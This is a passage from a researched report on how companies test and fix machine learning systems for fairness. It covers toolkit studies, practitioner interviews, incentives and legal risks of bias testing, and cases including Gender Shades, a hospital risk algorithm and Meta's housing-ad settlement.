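Nine of them assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring columns such as sex or address, an approach called fairness through unawareness. None of the seven considered whether the remaining columns might be proxies for the ones they had removed or ignored.

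The toolkits also influenced what people chose to predict. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Only two participants worried about changing the problem to suit the software. Most copied code straight from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through how the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would affect the students.

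The interviews lasted an hour, so participants had a reason to rush, but they said they would rush at work too. In a separate survey, 14 of 24 practitioners said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only 5 of 31 said their organization had a defined process for dealing with one.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, gave 30 practitioners a similar exercise with hospital data. Ten who had no practical experience with fairness methods did one task, took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and then did a second task. At first, they didn't naturally think about whether their models' outputs were fair. After the tutorial, the toolkits helped them start discussing gaps between groups and how to weigh those gaps against accuracy.

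However, 12 of the 30 participants ran every available metric without considering what each one meant, and accepted a model once it reached certain values on metrics they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the 10 beginners did this, but only 2 of the 11 most experienced participants. With 70 metrics to choose from, almost any model will look good on some of them, so a developer can end up d-hacking without meaning to mislead anyone.

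Talking to other people seemed to help participants more than the software did, though a knowledgeable colleague costs more than a free toolkit. All ten participants who had learned about fairness from researchers or from colleagues in other fields chose metrics that suited the problem. Some beginners said the interviewers' questions had taught them more than the toolkit had.

Both studies used invented assignments with nothing at stake. They are good evidence that competent people make these mistakes, but they can't show how often the mistakes end up in real products.

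*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) later found similar problems. It examined 204 public software projects that used at least one of 13 fairness toolkits, and about 4,200 posts reporting problems with them. Users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation, which method to use and how to check that it had worked. Many of the projects were learning exercises, so they may not resemble what companies build in private.

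Less popular tools can be hard even to install. Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, tried to get 41 fairness-testing tools working, allowing two hours for each, and succeeded with five. The others had problems such as outdated code, broken links or poor instructions. AIF360 was on the original list but not among the five, so the test may have been harsh.

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners and found that the main predictors of wanting to use a fairness toolkit were expecting it to work and already being in the habit of using it. Better instructions alone may therefore not be enough to get people to use one. A company might do better to make a fairness test a routine part of every release than to leave it to each developer, though the survey can't prove that this would cause people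 to use the toolkit well.

### Which practices seem worth the effort

Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, asked 155 people who work on machine learning to rate 28 fairness practices from the research literature. For each practice, people rated how much it improves fairness, how often they apply it and how much effort it takes, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The researchers then grouped practices with similar patterns of answers. The table shows where most of the answers fell for five of them:

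| Practice | Effect on fairness | Frequency of use | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using interviews, surveys and focus groups to define what fairness requires | High | Average | High to very high |
| Searching the data for signs of discrimination | High | Average to very high | Average to high |
| Rebalancing the training data | Average to high | Average to very high | Low to high |
| Generating sets of fairness tests | Average to very high | Average | Low to high |
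| Adjusting the model's outputs | High | Average | Low to high |

The survey had no direct question about whether each practice was worth the effort, but the ratings support adjusting the outputs. Cruz and Hardt's experiments also support this approach, for companies that may lawfully use it. Although respondents rated the effect of rebalancing the data lower, that practice is more common, possibly because it fits better into work that developers already do. Interviews and focus groups were among the three most laborious practices, but a company that skips them may measure the wrong thing.

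The researchers suggest that companies invest in a few demanding practices early on and add less demanding ones, such as fairness tests, later. This advice is based on respondents' opinions, not on measurements of hours or results. The researchers split the practices across three questionnaires, so only about 50 people rated each one. Most respondents had been in their current role for three years or less. All the examples came from COMPAS, the criminal risk score, and a practice that looks easy there could be much harder elsewhere.

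### Recommender systems

*Fairness Practices in Industry* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2022 interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. These systems choose which videos, posts or products to show someone.

Standard fairness metrics don't fit recommendation systems well. A loan applicant gets a yes or a no, but a video site ranks thousands of videos for each viewer, and a ranking that suits viewers may be unfair to the people who make the videos. Advertisers may have a claim to fair treatment too. The system's rankings also affect the data it learns from, because videos at the top get more views, which makes them look more popular.

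Participants said they had thousands of groups to compare and very little data on many of them. If a team tested 2,000 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it would expect about 100 false alarms even if the system treated every group alike. Seven participants also said they had no access to sensitive information such as race or gender.

The teams therefore invented their own tests, typically more than five new metrics per project. Half of the participants found it hard to reuse metrics that colleagues had built, because nobody had recorded what the metrics were for. Teams then had to repeat much of the work on the next project.

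Data and legal teams decided what information the engineers could use. A separate fairness team reviewed systems once they reached live testing, but its feedback was sometimes about a version the engineers had already replaced. Most participants could decide whether to act on the feedback.

Nine of the 11 people said they spent about 5% of their working time on reducing bias, or two hours in a 40-hour week. The other two said up to 10%. These figures are their own estimates and leave out the hours of the legal, data and fairness teams.

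### Systems built from bought-in parts

Many companies buy their models, which saves development costs but makes fairness work harder. Suppose an employer uses one vendor's software to extract information from résumés, a second vendor's to score candidates and a third's to assess video interviews. The employer has to test who gets through the whole process, because products that are fair separately can be unfair in combination. If it finds a gap between groups, it may not be able to tell which product caused it, and it can't retrain any of them.

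Das and colleagues point out that a company in this position can still adjust the outputs. But many methods for doing this require knowing each candidate's group, which raises the same legal problems that lenders face. The adjustment may also stop working when a vendor changes its product. If each of the three vendors updates its product four times a year, the employer's hiring system could change twelve times.

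Under New York's law, the employer is responsible for errors in the audit even when both the software and the auditor come from outside the company. Lara Shortz, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that she expected employers to be "on the hook" for faults in software that most of them had bought.

### What the published prices and estimates cover

Few auditors publish their prices. AI Audits USA, a website that sells audits, puts the starting price for auditing one tool under New York's law at around $1,500 to $2,000, with higher prices for complex cases. That covers only the auditor's fee, and the employer also has to pay for its own staff, its lawyers and any fix. At $200 an hour, $2,000 pays for ten hours, which may be enough to calculate impact ratios from a clean spreadsheet but not to investigate where the data came from or why a gap exists.

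The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for designing, testing and documenting products. The think tank CEPS (2021), whose cost study supported the European Commission's assessment of the Act, estimated that setting up a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. These are the most widely cited cost figures for the Act. A company pays the full amount only if it doesn't already have such a system, and later products cost less.

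The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used these figures to warn that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, which is about the highest setup estimate plus one year's maintenance. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that their assessment had left out quality management because most companies making AI systems already had it. Both sides may be right about different companies, since an established medical device maker probably has a quality management system and a new start-up probably doesn't. The figures also predate the final law and cover quality management in general, so they can't show what fairness testing alone would cost.

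More recent official estimates concern savings. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that its whole package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Simpler documentation for smaller companies would account for €225 million a year, eeNews Europe reported. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, called the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided. Even if the estimates are right, they are totals for paperwork across many companies and can't be used to work out the cost of testing one model.

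The European Commission warned that late standards and guidance could significantly increase the cost of complying with the AI Act, presumably because companies have to guess what the rules will require. The duties for standalone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027. In May 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advised companies not to wait, because auditing existing systems and preparing the documents takes a long time.

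### Why small firms struggle more

Much of this cost doesn't depend on a company's size. A quality management system that costs €71,400 a year to maintain would take 7% of revenue at a firm with sales of €1 million, but less than 0.01% at one with sales of €1 billion. In 2025 the European Commission proposed easing this burden by extending a simplified version of the requirement from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

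An employer with 80 applicants a year has too little data to measure an impact ratio precisely, and neither simpler paperwork nor more spending changes that. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told CFO (2023) that smaller companies should have their software vendor do the audit because they "won't have enough data to do a real audit".

The vendor can combine data from many customers and spread the cost among them. This is probably the only option a small employer can afford, but the pooled figure can hide large disparities, as it did at pymetrics. A small employer has too few applicants to check for them in its own hiring.

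## Why do companies put fairness work off?

Many small employers can't properly test their hiring software for fairness, but large technology companies often put off fairness testing even though they can do it. Cost alone doesn't explain the delay, because the same companies pay for other kinds of testing. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with people whose teams looked for security risks in advance but tended to investigate unfairness only after customers complained.

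The usual explanation is that fairness work brings a company costs now and few rewards later:

1. A biased model mostly harms people who don't pay for it, such as job applicants.
2. Buyers can't easily tell a fair model from an unfair one, so a fairer model doesn't sell for more.
3. Testing and fixing a model can delay its release, which costs revenue straight away.
4. If a test finds a gap between groups, the results may help someone sue the company.

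Plenty of interview evidence shows that companies resist delays, and some evidence suggests that customers' wishes and the fear of lawsuits matter. The claim about buyers is plausible but rests mostly on argument.

### Who bears the cost

Suppose a vendor is about to release software that screens job applicants. Testing it for bias and fixing it would delay the release by a month and cost $500,000 in sales. If the vendor releases it now, the software will wrongly reject 300 good applicants from one group, who will each lose $10,000 in pay before they find another job, or $3 million in total. The vendor pays none of that unless someone sues. If there is a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $4 million, the vendor's expected loss is $200,000, so releasing now saves it an expected $300,000. Waiting would make financial sense only if the chance of a lawsuit were above 12.5%.

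A manager may care even less about the lawsuit than this suggests, because the lost sales would show up this quarter, whereas a case could take years and someone else might have to deal with it by then.

The employer that buys the software may not lose much either, since it can usually replace a rejected applicant with someone almost as good. A lender has more to lose because it gives up the profit on every good payer it refuses.

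Practitioners say fairness depends on what customers want. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes a data science manager who said fairness would lose priority unless it "was explicitly framed as a product requirement".

The same pattern appears in *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a dissertation on recommender systems. One expert told Smith that serving a group of users badly was "a market vulnerability" because those users might leave. But another said that when a company has to choose between revenue and promoting less popular creators, its decision "might have no reason to be aligned with fairness".

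### Why buyers may not reward fairness

Suppose two vendors both say their hiring software is fair. One spends heavily on testing and charges more to cover it, and the other tests very little. An employer with 80 applicants a year has too little data to tell which claim is true, so it will probably buy the cheaper product. The careful vendor then has to cut its testing or lose customers. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the used-car market, where a seller can't get a good price for a sound car if buyers can't tell it from a bad one.

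A trustworthy audit could solve this problem, but the audits that New York City requires often lack the data to support a reassuring result. Large buyers could also test the products on their own applicants.

To test whether buyers would pay for fairness, researchers could offer them products with verified fairness ratings and compare what they would pay. The interview studies in this section didn't do this, so it's still possible that many buyers wouldn't pay more even with perfect information.

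### When a test becomes evidence

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and these may include an internal bias test. If the company found a gap between groups and did nothing, it can hardly say it didn't know. Andrus and colleagues found that company lawyers weighed this risk against the benefits of testing.

Companies often have lawyers commission fairness tests, because US law generally protects confidential legal advice from disclosure. But that protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company that uses a favorable test in its defense may have to hand over related material.

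Federal credit law also lets lenders keep the results of a voluntary "self-test" out of a lawsuit if they correct any likely violation. However, the test has to create information that the lender couldn't get from its existing records, for example by sending people to pose as customers. Comparing approval rates in the lender's own loan files, which is the obvious way to test a model, doesn't qualify.

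Acting on a bad result can also lead to a lawsuit. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones, and the city feared a disparate impact case. Firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled in their favor because the city had made a decision based on race without strong evidence that using the exam would have been unlawful. The Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair before anyone takes it. The ruling gives companies a reason to look for bias before release rather than afterwards.

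A lawsuit can still expose a disparity that a company never tested for. A plaintiff who gets as far as demanding documents can ask for records of the company's decisions and have an expert calculate the gap. But people are less likely to sue over a gap that nobody has measured, so a company may still gain by not testing. It is hard to know how often companies reason this way, because a company that decides against a test has little reason to announce it.

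### The early studies

Holstein and colleagues ran the first systematic study of what product teams needed to build fairer systems. They interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners online. Only 21% of respondents said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all".

About half of the respondents who were asked said their team often found serious fairness issues only after releasing a product, even though it had tested the product with users. A software engineer who worked on image classification said "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Among respondents whose teams hadn't found any problems, 80% suspected that there were some.

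Most interviewees said their organizations generally didn't reward fairness work, and they often did it in their own time. They wanted better measurements partly to persuade colleagues that a problem existed. One manager of a translation product said a hundred examples of the same failure would make it much easier to get people to fix the problem.

Holstein and colleagues deliberately contacted teams whose products had received bad press, so their interviewees may have cared about fairness more than most. The study is therefore better evidence of what hinders motivated people than of how a typical team behaves.

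In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues studied how companies organize work on responsible AI, which covers fairness along with issues such as transparency and accountability. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people who did this work at 19 organizations. Eleven of them did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs.

Most organizations acted only under outside pressure, most often bad publicity. Some interviewees used this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, which had exposed the problems with COMPAS, found out about a product. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Some volunteers risked their careers, and many struggled to get credit for the work in their performance reviews.

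### Ethics staff without authority

By the early 2020s, many technology companies had hired people to work on fairness officially. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The ethics staff's coworkers were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff lacked the authority and resources to make anyone follow their recommendations, so they had to rely on persuasion.

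Ali and colleagues identified three main obstacles. Companies organized their work around product launches, so a concern that might delay a launch could go unaddressed. Companies also rewarded measurable results, and it is hard to measure a harm that didn't happen. Finally, frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. Staff who had spent months winning over a product manager had to start again when that manager moved to another team.

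Employees took a personal risk when they raised concerns, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds. A company can therefore employ people to find problems and still discourage them from speaking up. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get these 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed some of the worst experiences. It may also have missed uneventful jobs that people saw little need to discuss.

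### Settling for a good enough test

*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025), also part of Smith's dissertation, reports interviews with 21 fairness experts from universities and companies. The experts described three constraints: other teams had competing priorities, fairness staff lacked power or data, and fairness staff needed support from senior managers. They responded by "satisficing", or accepting a satisfactory result instead of looking for the best one.

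Fairness work often competed with other priorities for time. One expert described product teams that said they had no capacity that quarter and suggested coming back in three to six months. Another said that even people who believed in fairness work had to weigh it against tasks more likely to get them promoted.

Smith gives examples of what satisficing looks like in practice:

- A team had a list of 12 to 15 personal characteristics to consider, but could test only some of them.
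- Staff who couldn't interview users in other countries set up test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended.
- Some evaluators chose simple metrics because senior managers could understand them.
- Teams without demographic data measured how unequally a platform distributed attention overall.

A measure of overall inequality can miss discrimination completely. Say a music service has four musicians, and two of them get 40% of the plays each while the others get 10% each. The measure is the same whether the two popular musicians are both men or a man and a woman.

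Several experts said their teams made a system as fair as they could without letting its performance fall below a fixed limit. This is similar to the search for a less discriminatory alternative, and it can bring real improvements. But the business team's limit takes priority over fairness. If it allows no loss of performance, a team working on fairness may be unable to change anything.

Smith argues that this approach is better than waiting for perfect conditions. That seems right when the only alternative is no test, and a team can improve a simple test later. The argument is less convincing if managers treat the simple test as proof that the system is fair.

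### Where fairness ranks in ordinary AI projects

People who specialize in fairness may work at companies that are unusually interested in it. To reach a broader group, Boufaied and colleagues recruited AI practitioners without mentioning fairness. They interviewed 26 people who had worked on projects in 23 countries, mostly in teams of 4 to 12.

| Topic | What the 26 participants reported |
|---|---|
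| Fairness against performance, usability or deadlines | 16 left fairness out of the decision, 6 treated it as negotiable and 4 treated it as a core value |
| Fairness against product features | 16 put features first, 5 put fairness first or balanced the two, 3 neglected fairness and 2 decided case by case |
| How they evaluated fairness | 12 did little or no evaluation, 11 used ordinary performance metrics and 3 used fairness metrics |

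"Negotiable" could mean asking for more time if a fairness problem was serious, or releasing the product on schedule and telling the customer that some problems remained.

The 11 participants who relied on ordinary performance metrics, such as accuracy, could easily have missed a large gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose a model is right for 95% of the 900 people in one group and 45% of the 100 people in another. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it is wrong more often than right for the smaller group. One participant said a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

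Teams that knew about a fairness problem didn't always measure it. An AI engineer in Ecuador told Boufaied and colleagues about a model that kept making mistakes on Black people because its training images came from the United States. The engineer said the team tried to collect more balanced data but didn't measure fairness, because its main concern was performance.

These figures don't show that 16 out of 26 companies ignore discrimination, because some participants worked on subjects such as wireless communication or satellite images, where comparing people by race or sex may make little sense. One participant's example of a fairness requirement concerned types of road. A few hadn't heard of AI fairness before the interview, so the researchers explained it to them.

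### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Deng and Balayn also led the two toolkit studies described earlier.

Practitioners in these studies said they had too few staff and too little time. Some could do only superficial bias tests because they had to fit them into the product team's schedule. Managers often pushed back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups struggled more than large companies because many were trying to survive and had no dedicated team.

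But the review also found progress. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative. Since 2023, many have described established procedures inside their companies. More companies have created specialist jobs, and some teams now consider fairness while still deciding what a model should predict. Some practitioners' performance targets even include documenting how models behave, which companies had rarely rewarded before.

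Most of this evidence of change comes from comparing different people at different times. Vaast's interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 are a partial exception. The practitioners thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

Companies can test more and still give fairness work low priority. A company can hire a fairness specialist and run a test before every release, but ignore the results when a deadline is close. The findings also depend on whom researchers interview. People with fairness jobs at large companies are likely to describe established procedures, while Boufaied and colleagues recruited practitioners in general and mostly found little or no fairness evaluation. The gap between large and small companies may be growing, though neither study measured this.

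The figure of 120 studies is a count of papers, not companies, and several papers may describe the same few employers. The studies also cover responsible AI in general, including privacy and safety, so they don't all show that companies put off fairness work in particular.

Nearly two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why someone feels unable to do a job properly. But people who work on responsible AI have a reason to think it deserves more money, and most studies didn't check what they said against budgets, release records or the views of the executives who made the decisions.

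The participants were also mostly Western, and only nine of the studies included people from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the United States, stating in one place that about 80% of the studies had American participants and in another that 38% recruited there. Most of the research was also done before companies widely used generative AI. All nine reviewers had published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they were partly assessing their own field and one of its largest employers.

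### Cuts to ethics teams

While researchers were finding more specialist jobs, several large companies were breaking up their best-known ethics teams. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team that November, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. The team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had co-authored the study by Rakova and colleagues. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI that sets company policy. Later that year, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI. In early 2024, Google split up the group that reviewed its AI projects for ethical problems.

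These cuts fit the argument about incentives, especially where companies moved people to products they were racing to release. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because Twitter laid off about half of its workforce at the same time, and Microsoft and Meta were also making large cuts elsewhere. Some staff also continued similar work in other departments.

Moving ethics staff into product teams could help them see problems earlier, but they would then report to managers whose success depends on the launch. For this reason, one expert Smith interviewed thought fairness evaluators should stay separate from the people building the model.

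Less is known about fairness staffing in 2025 and 2026. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2024 and 2025 described more specialist roles in responsible AI, but far fewer staff than in ordinary development, and some of the jobs were insecure. OpenAI and Anthropic both published bias tests in their 2026 system cards, so both companies still do some of this work. Published test results don't show how many people work on fairness or whether they can delay a release, and companies rarely disclose either.

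### Does fairness pay?

The main objection to these explanations is that fairness can be good for business. A fairer model might bring in customers whom competitors overlook, protect the company's reputation and appeal to buyers who worry about discrimination. Practitioners often make these arguments because managers find them persuasive. One of Smith's experts added that a company has to earn money for its fairness work to continue.

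The argument about new customers is strongest in lending. In the earlier example, the bank refused 60 people in group B who would have repaid. At a profit of 10 per loan, it gave up 600, compared with a total profit of 7,000. It also gave up 800 by refusing 80 people in group A who would have repaid. The bank therefore has a financial reason to predict repayment better in both groups, but not necessarily to make the groups' results more equal.

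Upstart is the closest thing to a real test of this argument, and its results were mixed. Upstart, which earns a fee on each loan, would have gained financially from the fairer models, but the banks and investors that funded the loans would not have.

Fairness is easier to sell when customers can see it and benefit from it themselves. In 2021 Google introduced Real Tone, a set of changes that helped its Pixel phones photograph darker skin more accurately, and then advertised it during the Super Bowl. Google evidently expected Real Tone to sell phones, although the advertisement isn't evidence that it did. Fairness is harder to see in hiring software than in a phone's photos, because a rejected applicant usually can't see how the software treated anyone else.

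Employers who bought Pymetrics's hiring software may have wanted a fair product, but they couldn't check whether it was fair. They could see only that it had passed a test, and its pooled results looked acceptable even though some individual positions showed adverse impact.

Some evidence suggests that customer demand changes what companies do. Deng and colleagues describe two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions got more support once customers asked for it. Demand may do less for fairness, because customers can read an explanation but may not be able to see a small difference in selection rates without thousands of records.

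The reputation argument has a different weakness. A company can often improve its image more cheaply by publishing principles or adopting a toolkit than by delaying a product. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which companies used fairness tools mainly for public relations, or acted ethically only when it suited the business. Practitioners also worried that arguments about profit would lead to superficial compliance. Managers who approve a fairness program to protect the brand have a reason to stop once it looks good to outsiders.

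The business case for fairness can still help. It probably helps most when the people a model disadvantages are also customers, when they can see the difference, and when the fairer model is also a better one, but hiring software often meets none of these conditions.

Practitioners in the review also said that they could get more support by pointing to regulation, sometimes before it had taken effect. A legal requirement could make it more expensive for the vendor to release an untested product. It would also apply to competitors, so a careful vendor would have less reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper one. But this works only if companies expect someone to enforce the law, and New York City's employers had little reason to expect that in the first two years of Local Law 144.

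## What changed when researchers or prosecutors forced companies to act?

Some companies have changed their systems after a public test or a lawsuit, and in three well-known cases researchers measured the result. These cases are famous partly because the companies responded, so they can't show how often outside pressure works.

### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. They collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, labelled them by gender and skin tone, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The products misclassified 6% to 12% of the faces overall. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women.

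Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same test again in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study hadn't named:

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos (not named in 2018) | Not tested | 22.5% |
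| Amazon (not named in 2018) | Not tested | 31.4% |

The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that naming a company makes it fix its product. The timing supports this, as does the fact that the named companies improved most for the group the study had highlighted. But nobody had tested the comparison companies, Amazon and Kairos, the first time, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The sample was also only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name. The named companies also knew what kind of photos the test used, so they may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on other photos.

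IBM had tested its new version on its own set of parliamentary photos and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the outside test found 17%.

People may still object to a product after it becomes more accurate. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guess people's gender and age, a decision it could not have reached from error rates alone.

### Health care

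Many US hospitals use software to pick out patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Their records from a large hospital covered about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients and included the software's risk scores and the patients' later health.

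Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to it. If a hospital will spend $10,000 on a white patient and $8,200 on an equally ill Black patient, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the white patient higher. A fairness test that used cost as the true outcome would have missed this problem.

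The researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted chronic conditions.

Researchers who found racial bias in an algorithm that scored patients' health risk contacted its manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the new score works on past records, but it doesn't show how many hospitals adopted it or whether more Black patients then got help.

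### The case against Meta

Meta took much longer to change. It settled with the US government nearly six years after ProPublica first revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. Meta had restricted such targeting in 2019, but the government argued that the company's algorithms could still discriminate when choosing which targeted users saw an ad. For example, a landlord might aim an ad at everyone in a city, but the algorithm might show it mostly to white users because it predicted that they were more likely to click.

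The Department of Housing and Urban Development began the case against Meta with a complaint in August 2018. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a new system for delivering housing ads and to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers.

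Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. That is almost nothing to a company of its size, so the threat of a trial probably mattered more. The department announced that the settlement would end and the case would go to court if the new system didn't satisfy the government by the end of 2022.

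### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), compares the users who have seen an ad (its actual audience) with the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days (its eligible audience).

The comparison counts impressions, which are single showings of an ad. If a group's members received 50% of all the ads shown to the eligible audience in the past month, they should receive about 50% of the showings of this ad. Write e for a group's share of the eligible audience's impressions and d for its share of the ad's impressions. Then

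variance = ½ × (the sum of |e − d| over all groups).

If women should get 50% of the showings but get 40%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from men to women to match the baseline. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postal areas with BISG. It assigns a user to a racial group if the probability is above 50%.

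To change who sees an ad, VRS changes how much Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf. Whenever a user could see an ad, Meta holds an auction among advertisers, and the ad with the highest total value wins. As Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain, the total value is

bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality score.

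Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 100 and a quality score of 1. Meta predicts a 3% chance that a certain man will click and a 2% chance that a certain woman will, so the ad is worth 4 in his auction and 3 in hers. If a rival ad is worth 3.5 in both auctions, only the man sees the housing ad. If too few women have been seeing the ad, VRS might raise the bid to 130 for users like her. The ad is then worth 3.6 in her auction and wins.

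VRS adjusts a bid by predicting whether a higher or lower one would reduce the variance. It bases this prediction on a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, without receiving the user's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used those attributes directly. Whether it uses them directly may still matter in law, even if it makes no difference to who sees the ad.

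### The targets and Guidehouse's checks

The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. Meta had to keep a set share of housing ads below a variance of 10%, and a smaller share below 5%. The targets rose after the first stage. The table shows them for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with Meta's results from the first and fifth reports by Guidehouse, the consultancy that checked compliance:

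| Share of ads within the limit | First target | January–April 2023 | Full target | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% limit | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% limit | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% limit | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% limit | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. But an ad can meet even the 5% limit and still reach a small group much less than it should. Suppose Black users should get 15% of an ad's showings and white users 55%, but they get 10% and 60%. The variance is only 5%, but Black users see the ad at 0.67 times the expected rate and white users at 1.09 times, a ratio of 0.61. A hiring tool with that ratio would fail the four-fifths rule, although the rule doesn't apply to ads.

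Guidehouse was more independent than an auditor under New York's Local Law 144. Meta proposed and paid it, but the government had to consent, and neither side could propose a reviewer it had already hired for this case. If Meta refused to hand over information needed to verify the targets, a judge could settle the dispute.

Guidehouse's checks were still narrow. It recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the totals. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations on invented users and ads because it didn't have data on individual users.

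Those tests showed how much the privacy protections could affect the results. Meta adds random noise to its race figures so that nobody can identify individual users. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), 54% of the invented ads met the 5% limit without the noise and only 33% with it, so the noise made Meta look worse. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data. The fifth report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), identified conditions in which noise could make compliance look better, but concluded that these conditions didn't change the outcome for that period.

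The results also depended on the 50% threshold for estimating race. Guidehouse accepted it because researchers and regulators commonly use it. Common use is a reasonable defence of Meta's choice, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for people who see housing ads. Guidehouse couldn't compare the estimates with users' self-reported race because Meta doesn't hold that data.

### What the settlement allowed

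Imana and colleagues found three ways in which Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads.

First, the targets are based on how many times an ad is shown, not on how many people see it. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half of the showings, so the variance can be zero.

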